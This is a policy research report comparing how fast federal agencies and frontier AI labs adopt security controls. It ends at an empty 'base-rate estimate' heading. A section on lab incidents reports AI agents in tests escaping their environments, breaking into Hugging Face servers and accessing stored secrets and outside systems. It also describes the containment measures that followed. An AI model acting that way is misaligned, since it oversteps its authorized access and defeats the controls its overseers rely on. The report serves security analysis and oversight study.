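VA had fixed 215 of the 442 weaknesses by October 2024 and fixed another 164 over the next nine months. Its work on the broader problems was much slower, even though it took place under the same leaders and the same congressional scrutiny. This supports the idea that the type of work affects how quickly it gets done. But the comparison is inexact, because one broad action may take far more work than changing a setting. VA reported these numbers itself, although GAO judged the repair data for the systems reliable enough to use.

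The two old high-risk flaws at VA don't fit the explanation well. They were specific problems with a clear time limit, and GAO could check them. VA had also failed to update the repair date for one high-risk flaw that was 15 months overdue. But the time limit came from VA's own policy, and CISA can't see most internal flaws from the internet. VA may have felt less pressure to fix them than to fix a flaw that CISA could detect.

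Other specific orders have failed too, including the logging rule and the deadline for inventories of connected devices. In both cases, agencies had to do much of the checking themselves. Logging also required them to change old software, and a deadline doesn't make that work easier.

One broad redesign, however, is making steady progress. DISA is moving defense agencies from their separate networks to a shared one called DODNet. It moved more than 900 sites in two years and, by December 2026, was moving about 40 a month. DISA says it sped up the work by moving sites by location instead of one organization at a time, but 40 a month is only slightly above its two-year average. Even without much acceleration, the project shows that an agency can make progress on a large redesign by dividing it into similar, easily counted jobs.

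A better explanation is that agencies move quickly when a fix already exists, they can repeat it without rewriting old software, and outsiders can check whether they have done it. It is hard to separate the effects of these conditions using the evidence, because the orders that are easiest to check often require the least work. CISA may also choose tasks for its directives partly because agencies can finish them.

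### The Defense Department's zero trust deadline

The Defense Department has far more money than any civilian agency. It accounts for almost half of federal discretionary spending, and the president requested $1.5 trillion for it in fiscal year 2027, up 44 percent from the year before, according to GAO. If a lack of money were the main reason for slow adoption, the department should be well ahead of civilian agencies.

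The Defense Department has given itself more time than the civilian agencies had. All its parts and supporting contractors must reach a "target" level of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 2027) and an advanced level by fiscal year 2032.

The most detailed public numbers come from GAO's yearly reviews of the department's major business programs, which handle work such as payroll, health care and logistics. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 programs, and the next review, in September 2026, covers 18. The 2026 figures come from MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*.

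| Major business programs | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Programs reviewed | 24 | 18 |
| Reported implementing zero trust | 20 | 12 |
| Had no plan to meet the 2027 deadline | 4 | 6 |
| Lacked an approved cybersecurity strategy | 2 | 3 |

The share of programs implementing zero trust fell from 83 to 67 percent. Individual programs may not have gone backward, because GAO reviewed a different number of programs each year, but the later figures don't show a rush to meet the deadline. ExecutiveGov reported that three of the six programs not yet using zero trust said they planned to adopt it, while MeriTalk reported that all six lacked plans. Both reports can be true if three programs intend to adopt it but have not written a plan.

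In November 2026, Bird said that 20 of the department's 24 major technology programs had begun adopting zero trust. He was almost certainly restating GAO's 2025 result, since the numbers match and he dated his figure to 2025, so his statement should not count as separate evidence. GAO had published the weaker result almost two months before he spoke. Bird's figure also depends on questionnaires that the programs filled in, and "implementing" can mean very different amounts of progress. The figure does not cover weapons or intelligence systems.

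DISA's work on shared networks gives a better idea of what the department has installed. By June 2026, DISA had installed its zero trust system, Thunderdome, at more than 500 sites. By December, DODNet had more than 34,000 users on its unclassified side and about 10,000 on its secret side. Those users are a small part of a department with more than two million military and civilian personnel, although the military services also run their own networks.

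Much of the remaining work falls in the final year. About 15 networks still have to join DODNet. The 11 combatant commands, which direct military operations around the world, are due to start moving to a shared environment in fiscal year 2027. DISA was still reviewing the schedule for Indo-Pacific Command. McArthur complained of having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets," which suggests that the Pentagon has some of the same inventory problems as the civilian agencies.

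The department also has to check whether its components have reached the target. It had two approved assessment teams in September 2026 and was working to add more. Some components may well finish on time, but it seems unlikely that the whole department will have reached the target and been independently checked by September 2027.

A large budget helps less if most of it goes to keeping existing systems running. The 18 Defense Department business programs in GAO's latest review are 18 years old on average, and 74 percent of their planned spending is for operation and maintenance. In the 2025 review, 12 programs reported cost increases, with a median increase of $173.5 million, and seven reported delays of three months to four years. The department has also never passed a full financial audit, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace how much it spends on security and what it gets in return.

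The high priority given to national defense doesn't necessarily extend to the security of defense networks. Davies said that the department considered every decision in terms of getting capabilities to troops quickly, and that she wanted to reduce bureaucracy and compliance work. That could speed up useful security purchases or encourage people to skip checks. McArthur said that over the previous six to nine months, Pentagon leaders had stressed maintaining technology like a weapon system, which suggests that such attention is fairly recent.

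### The Air Force cloud breach

In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Cloud One, which the Air Force began in 2017, uses services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It supports programs that handle air defense data, munitions, pay and maintenance, according to *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, the Reuters report carried by Global News.

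Reuters' sources said staff had found the intrusion within about the past month, while upgrading the system. The hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud system that administrators use to manage everything else. An intruder there may be able to affect many applications without breaking into each one.

The Air Force responded by blocking updates to applications on the platform, which also prevented staff from installing fixes for newly disclosed flaws. An organization that depends on one shared platform can patch many applications quickly, but a breach can stop all patching at once.

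The breach is evidence against the idea that money and modern technology are enough. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to get in. But we can learn little from the breach about the speed of patching. The sources spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not identify the flaw, the hackers, the full extent of the intrusion or whether the hackers had stolen any data. If no patch existed for the flaw, faster patching could not have prevented the breach. The Air Force declined to discuss its vulnerabilities.

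Hackers who appeared to be Chinese recently compromised an unclassified analysis system used by the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack*. The breach does not show how well these agencies protect their classified networks.

### Classified systems and nuclear weapons

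In January 2022, President Biden extended the main requirements of his 2021 order to national security systems through National Security Memorandum 8. Agencies had 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption, and they also had to plan for zero trust. Agency heads could approve exceptions. The memorandum also let the director of the National Security Agency issue binding directives for national security systems, a power similar to CISA's over civilian systems.

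This removed one weakness in the older arrangement by giving someone clear authority to order fixes across agencies. But no published scorecard shows how many national security systems met the 180-day deadline, how many received exceptions, or how quickly agencies obey the directives.

More is known about NNSA, because GAO published a review of its cybersecurity in September 2022. GAO looked for six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for risk and monitoring systems continuously. It examined office technology, the equipment that controls factories and buildings, and the technology in nuclear weapons or in contact with them.

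NNSA had most of the six practices in place for office technology and was following most of them for the weapons. It had not fully adopted any of them for its factory and building equipment. That equipment matters because someone who tampers with a machine tool could damage a weapons part without touching the weapon's electronics. GAO said NNSA had not yet determined what resources it needed to secure this equipment. NNSA had also not developed a strategy for cyber threats specific to nuclear weapons technology.

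Contractors run NNSA's laboratories and production plants, and they hire subcontractors. NNSA required the contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts made them responsible for it. Authority was therefore unclear even in the nuclear weapons program, as it was in civilian agencies.

The review is four years old, and NNSA may have closed many of these gaps. It assessed management practices and did not show that anyone could steal weapons designs. More recently, in November 2026, GAO recommended that the Energy Department as a whole fully identify the people and other actors on its networks in its zero trust plan. GAO made only that one recommendation to Energy, compared with six to Health and Human Services, so Energy's planning was fairly good. But GAO's review covered civilian guidance, which has little bearing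 on classified weapons networks.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

The best public evidence about a secret government network comes from a failure at the CIA, where an employee stole a large collection of hacking tools from the Center for Cyber Intelligence in 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing material from the theft in March 2017. A CIA task force finished an internal review that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released redacted parts of it in 2020.

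The task force estimated that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The CIA could not narrow that range or determine exactly what the employee took, because it did not monitor users' activity on the network and had poor server logs.

The center also lacked other basic protections. Users shared administrator passwords. The center had no effective controls on removable storage, such as USB drives, and users could reach old files indefinitely. It had not divided most of its sensitive tools into separate compartments, so someone with access to one might be able to reach many others.

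These are failures of least privilege, login security and logging, practices that civilian agencies have also struggled to adopt. Limits on access and removable storage could have reduced how much the thief took, and monitoring could have revealed the theft much earlier. Keeping the network separate from the internet would not have stopped him, because he worked inside the agency. Stronger login checks alone might not have stopped him either.

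The task force said that the center had put building cyber weapons, its main job, ahead of securing its own systems. Security suffered even though the CIA had money, skilled people and an obvious reason to keep the weapons secret. Its hackers also knew better than almost anyone how intruders exploit weak security.

One unit's failure in 2016 is not representative of the intelligence agencies today. The CIA had good reason to tighten its controls after such a damaging loss, but outsiders can't easily check how much it did, because it doesn't publish audits like OPM's.

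### What classification hides

Classification makes both success and failure hard to see. An agency might have phishing-resistant login on every classified network, or lose important files, without disclosing it. The public learned about the CIA theft because WikiLeaks published the material and a senator later released part of the review.

The cases that become public overrepresent thefts by people who want attention and large breaches that many officials know about. A foreign spy service would normally keep its access secret. The CIA task force warned that if the thief in its own case had passed the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

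Civilian measures also leave out some of the strongest protections for classified systems. Agencies can keep these networks physically separate from the internet, put them in guarded rooms and investigate the people who use them. These protections do less against a trusted employee, but they might make a classified network with old software much harder for an outside hacker to reach than a fully patched public website.

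Public evidence shows that money and an important mission do not guarantee fast adoption. The Defense Department's business systems, NNSA's factory equipment in 2022 and the CIA's tools network in 2016 are all counterexamples. The evidence does not show whether classified systems are, on average, as slow to improve as civilian ones, or whether extra money made a difference. To settle those questions, outsiders would need secret figures, such as the share of classified systems that met the 180-day deadline in 2022.

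## The security record of the frontier AI labs

The frontier AI labs publish much less about their defenses than civilian agencies do, and no auditor with GAO's access inspects them and reports to the public. The evidence consists of the labs' own statements, estimates by people familiar with the labs, and incidents that became public. Most of the detail concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not be typical of the industry.

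### RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training its Gemini Ultra model, but anyone who copies a model's weights can run it cheaply, without the lab's restrictions or monitoring.

The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level specifies which attackers a lab's defenses should usually stop.

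| Level | Attackers | Example controls | Federal yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege | CISA's Traditional stage of zero trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys | Initial stage |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard | Advanced stage |
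| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Optimal stage, FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI |

The limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware releases no more than one megabyte per second. A thief with full control of the server would still need about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the lab time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this control extremely useful, while others thought it would hurt legitimate work without stopping a thief.

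They disagreed even more about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance test. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

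A lab also can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal that copy, however well the lab guards the first.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A lab also has to protect its algorithmic ideas, the techniques that improve its models or make them cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's levels to cover these ideas. They cite research showing that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that steals such ideas can use them in several generations of its own models, if it has the chips, data and engineers.

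A lab can keep a model's weights, which are one enormous file, on a few guarded servers, but an idea may fit into a few sentences and exists in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. Experts at a workshop for the study said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

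The main defense is compartmentalization, which means that each employee learns only what their work requires. The first two levels require little more than ordinary good practice. At the top two, a lab might have to move research into shielded facilities, vet staff to government standards, and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. This would be a drastic change for labs that recruit from universities and rely on open discussion to solve problems.

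### Where the labs are thought to stand

In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three years. This role gives her good contacts at the labs and a reason to emphasize their weaknesses. She said that the estimate was her own and that no public information could confirm it.

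If she was right, most labs could not reliably stop a disgruntled employee in 2025, let alone a foreign intelligence service. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. But her estimate predates the security work that OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a report by the founders of the firm Gladstone AI, was much more pessimistic. It described all the frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had access to them. Harris and Harris had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence operatives. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

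These claims are hard to check because many of the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include phishing attempts against OpenAI staff, a theft by a Google engineer, and the Microsoft key that hackers used to read government email. These cases show that China targets American AI companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has penetrated every lab. Gladstone was also arguing for planning a national superintelligence project, and that argument is stronger if private labs are insecure. But it acknowledged that most labs had improved somewhat since its earlier work.

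Others have repeated Gladstone's findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) takes many of its examples of weak lab security from Gladstone's report. Arnold thought Gladstone probably got its unusual access through its relationship with the federal government.

The labs describe their own security more favorably and less specifically. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ties its protections to its models' capabilities. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard intended to make the weights harder to steal, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). "Level 3" is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not mean RAND's SL3.

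Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of security and safety goals. Anthropic says these are public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

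The public copy of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers. Full-time employees, the board and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the whole text. The redactions are sensible, but they mean outsiders cannot verify some of Anthropic's grades. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

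OpenAI has announced a pilot program that will give four outside research groups access to models, source code and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, one of the groups, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons. The groups will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them. This research is useful, but it won't show how many of OpenAI's systems require strong authentication or keep adequate logs. Federal auditors publish that kind of information about agencies.

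### Thefts and intrusions

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly from an AI company. It cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Most of the other known losses involve ideas and documents. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

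Three more cases became public in 2026. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in less than 72 hours. They used a malicious image on a public developer forum to reach an internal code repository. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI use and that OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

In October, a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in business software from other companies. Its human researchers had failed for several days, but its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, that Anthropic's monitoring had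 flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cyber tools to the US government and benefits from an alarming story, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae, Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something important and that Anthropic could have done much better.

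In the third case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him over a hidden recorder, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge has not been proven in court. According to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, a colleague found the recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room about two days after someone put it there. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

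Infobae concluded that the labs guard their models very tightly but protect their ordinary business systems only about as well as any other company does. The claim about models is less certain. No public account shows that anyone in these three cases tried to take the weights, so the protections around them may not have been tested. The intruders did reach code and internal messages, which are likely to contain a lab's algorithmic ideas.

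The Hacktron case is especially worrying because it took three people only three days. They look more like the opportunistic professionals that SL2 is meant to stop than a foreign intelligence service. AI agents let a small team do work that once took a larger one, so defenses that met SL2 in 2024 may no longer stop the same kind of attacker.

OpenAI's staff had warned about some of these weaknesses. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with leaders since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This was a failure of least privilege, similar to the one that made the CIA's hacking tools easy to steal. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one does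 not contain model weights.

### Models that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

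The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company's test environment was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

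Containing a model and preventing theft are different problems. A thief has to reach something valuable and carry it away, whereas a model under test is already running on the lab's machines. In these cases, the testers had also turned off the model's usual safeguards and asked it to find weaknesses. A lab that stopped every thief could still let a model escape through a misconfigured test, and a perfectly sealed test environment would not protect against a recorder in a conference room.

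Some controls help both to prevent theft and to contain models. If a server can't send data to the internet by default, a thief has trouble copying files out and a model has trouble reaching other companies. A failure to contain a model can also become a security breach, as it did when OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems and found its secrets.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company's internal security did not contribute to its three incidents, because they happened in someone else's environment. That is fair with regard to theft. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward. Federal agencies remain responsible for systems that contractors run for them, and the same standard seems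 reasonable for a lab that provides a model without its safeguards.

OpenAI's case was harder to prevent by ordinary means because its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, for which no patch existed. A second barrier around the test environment might have helped, and better knowledge of the models would have helped too. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly.

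California's attorney general sued OpenAI over these failures on November 16, alleging at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected security. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models. That would be stronger outside control than any the company has accepted voluntarily.

### What changed within weeks

Both labs made large changes by the end of August. Both paused some of their reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The entries for OpenAI come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

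| | OpenAI, as of August 18 | Anthropic, as of August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks |
| Added | Stronger isolation; monitoring of training and tests that use tools | A filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen; security practices for outside testers |
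| Unfinished | Largest planned training run on hold; many Astra workloads still paused | Some training environments awaiting review or a better filter; known faults in test environments |

OpenAI published its account less than four weeks after AP reported the Hugging Face incident. Under its new monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the model's work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it supervises, which is a considerable amount for a company that is short of chips.

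In August, OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. Anthropic had shifted about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, before the July incidents. Fortune (2026) also reports that this shift began in April.

Anthropic's spring project is the closest lab equivalent to the federal zero trust work. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other before communicating. It paused most new product features and did not let teams return to their old work until they had met strict criteria. Most teams met the criteria by early summer, after about three months.

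No federal agency described in the public audits has rebuilt so much so quickly. The nearest federal equivalent, the 2015 login sprint, was much narrower. A lab's chief executive can move 150 engineers in a week without waiting for a budget from Congress, and most of a lab's systems are only a few years old.

But the labs' accounts are much harder to verify. Neither company published the share of its systems that had the new controls, so a lab with serious gaps in its logs could truthfully say it was "improving" them. The spring project also missed important weaknesses. It did not cover the tests that outside companies ran or stop Cathedral from getting in through outside business software a few months later.

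The labs look slower if their response is measured from the first warning. OpenAI employees were raising concerns before late 2022, and the large reassignment of engineers came nearly four years later, in August 2026. The company made other security changes in between, including hiring a new security chief in 2024. But its record resembles that of OPM, whose leaders had heard about the missing smart cards for years and acted fastest after a public disaster.

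### Pressure to relax

Labs have a commercial reason to protect their models, since a stolen model can help a competitor. But if a hostile state uses a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab, so a lab that spends only enough to protect its business will probably spend too little on security.

Competition makes this worse. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security," Reuters reported. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company probably expected only minor punishment for bad security, while its leaders would lose their power if it fell behind. He stressed that this was a guess. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell shares to the public, and delays to new models could make that harder.

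The pauses of 2026 are evidence that AI labs will sometimes accept delays to improve security. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and Anthropic gave up months of product work before any public incident forced it to. But these decisions are easy to reverse. Anthropic's policy allows it to revise its security goals, although the company says it will try not to lower them just because it failed to meet them. The company also says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if other labs don't.

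Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that there was no guarantee either lab would give itself enough time before moving on, and that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had recently left. After Reuters asked OpenAI about its employees' warnings, the company announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint."

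## What the record predicts for state-run and lab-run AI projects

In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing it, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. That role could range from advising the labs to taking over their most advanced work. Federal agencies' cybersecurity record is much better evidence about some of these possibilities than about others.

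### Three arrangements

An AI project run on an agency's existing networks would inherit the old software, incomplete inventories and yearly budgets that have held agencies back. The main proposals for a state project call for new buildings instead, but some records, such as payroll and personnel files, would probably still be kept on the parent agency's ordinary systems. The hackers who broke into OPM took records of this kind, and a spy could use a list of an AI project's staff to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

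The government could build a new facility and staff it from the labs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes data centers that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first and would run finished models but not do the main stage of training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. A new site would have no mainframes to replace, but this arrangement can divide authority, as it has between the National Nuclear Security Administration and the contractors that run its nuclear weapons sites.

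A lab could also keep the project and follow security standards set by the government. It would keep its engineers, its fast purchasing and its fairly new systems.

| Cause of delay | Existing agency networks | New government facility | Lab under government standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Carries over | Mostly disappears | Mostly absent, though shared code and business software remain |
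| Yearly budgets | Carries over | Carries over unless Congress makes an exception | Affects only the government's inspectors |
| Slow purchasing | Carries over | Carries over, for scarcer equipment | Company buys freely but still waits for special hardware |
| Too few staff | Carries over | Clearances may exclude many researchers | Lab keeps its staff; government must hire inspectors |
| Divided authority | Carries over | Likely between government and contractors | Likely between lab, auditors and government |
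| Weak penalties | Carries over | Depends on who can stop the work | Depends on the law |

Congress could fix the budget problem by granting "no-year" funding, as Harris and Harris recommend. An agency can carry this money over from one year to the next, so a late budget would not freeze the project. Congress is usually reluctant to grant it because lawmakers give up some control over the agency. Purchasing may be harder to speed up because many data center components have waiting lists of several years. An exemption from purchasing rules would not get them built sooner, although emergency powers could move the project up the list.

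### What a state can offer

The usual argument for state involvement is that a company can't defend itself against a major foreign intelligence service. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this case in *AI Security Priorities*, after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The group ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority. A lab can't credibly threaten to retaliate against another country. Employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments, co-wrote the paper, which discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business.

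Harris and Harris go further, arguing that only the intelligence agencies know the most advanced attacks, so they must help design the data centers and even the chips. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government mainly to supervision, security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the labs supplied the technical expertise. This arrangement is much closer to a new facility staffed from the labs than to an ordinary agency program, and the agencies' record supports their caution.

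People often say that states have intelligence, physical protection and vetting that labs lack. Intelligence is the easiest of these to share, because the government can warn a lab about an attack without owning the lab. Harris and Harris recommend regular briefings even if there is no national project.

Labs can copy much of the physical protection if they pay for it. The intelligence community has construction standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts them for private labs, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside.

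Vetting is the state's strongest advantage because a private employer has less access to official records and less legal power to investigate its staff. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier vetting program for labs but are unsure whether any private program would be enough at SL5. Congress could narrow this gap with special screening rules, for which Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

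Government vetting has its own problems, however. Harris and Harris were told that Top Secret clearances take too long and overlook useful public information. A clearance also can't guarantee loyalty, as when a CIA employee took the agency's hacking tools. Strict vetting rules could exclude many of the people a project needs, since a senior researcher at one lab estimated that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad.

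### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought asks whether the United States and its allies should combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because attackers would have fewer security systems to target and the project would have more money and closer ties to government security agencies.

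But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so other countries might attack it harder and sooner, leaving it less time to prepare. It could also have more weak points than several smaller projects if it employed many more people in many more buildings. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear. It suspects centralization would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

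Whether a single project would be safer than several labs depends on how likely each is to suffer a theft. Suppose three labs each have a 20 percent chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is a 49 percent chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer by this measure even if stronger attacks raised its risk to 40 percent. But if the government helped the three labs cut their risk to 10 percent each, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27 percent, and the single project would be less safe. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that a single project would have more to steal.

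Much therefore depends on whether the government can secure several organizations at once. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but admits that its authors are not security experts. CISA's record with civilian agencies suggests that the government could probably get several labs to fix specific weaknesses. Bringing all of them to SL5 would be much harder because it would require broad redesigns.

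Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Someone could accept its analysis of theft and still disagree with that conclusion.

### Rules and the power to enforce them

If the labs keep their projects, the government has to decide how much security to require of them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) reviews seven systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four approaches for AI.

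| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress makes security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Developers must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Labs regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

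These ratings are judgments, and "high" compliance looks optimistic given the federal record. FISMA is also a law, and agencies have missed many of the deadlines set under it. But the compulsory approach would have several features that FISMA lacks, such as graduated penalties and the power to suspend a developer's operations. A fine should also affect a company more than an agency, which would pay it with public money.

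Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would introduce the rules in stages. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their models, and the requirements would become stricter as the risks grow. Companies might eventually need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Phasing in the rules would give labs time to adapt, but a lab that waited for the strictest rules before ordering special hardware could be years late in meeting them.

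US policy in October 2026 was closest to self-regulation. Under a White House accord, AI companies agreed to voluntary standards and to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is useful but doesn't establish whether a spy could copy the weights.

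A state-run project would need someone with the power to stop it, too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. The paper recommends seven safety features:

- channels for reporting dangers quickly
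- rules for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and a separate team that monitors risk
- a division to track rivals and prepare for diplomacy
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on research that AI systems carry out themselves

OPM's inspector general complained that there was no consequence for running a system without authorization. The board and the pause rules address that weakness. A board that could refuse to approve the next training run would create a consequence, though it would face heavy pressure to approve.

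Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a federal success, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the White House. Within a year, delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The task was narrow and the result was easy to measure, as with many of the things civilian agencies have done quickly.

### A base-rate estimate

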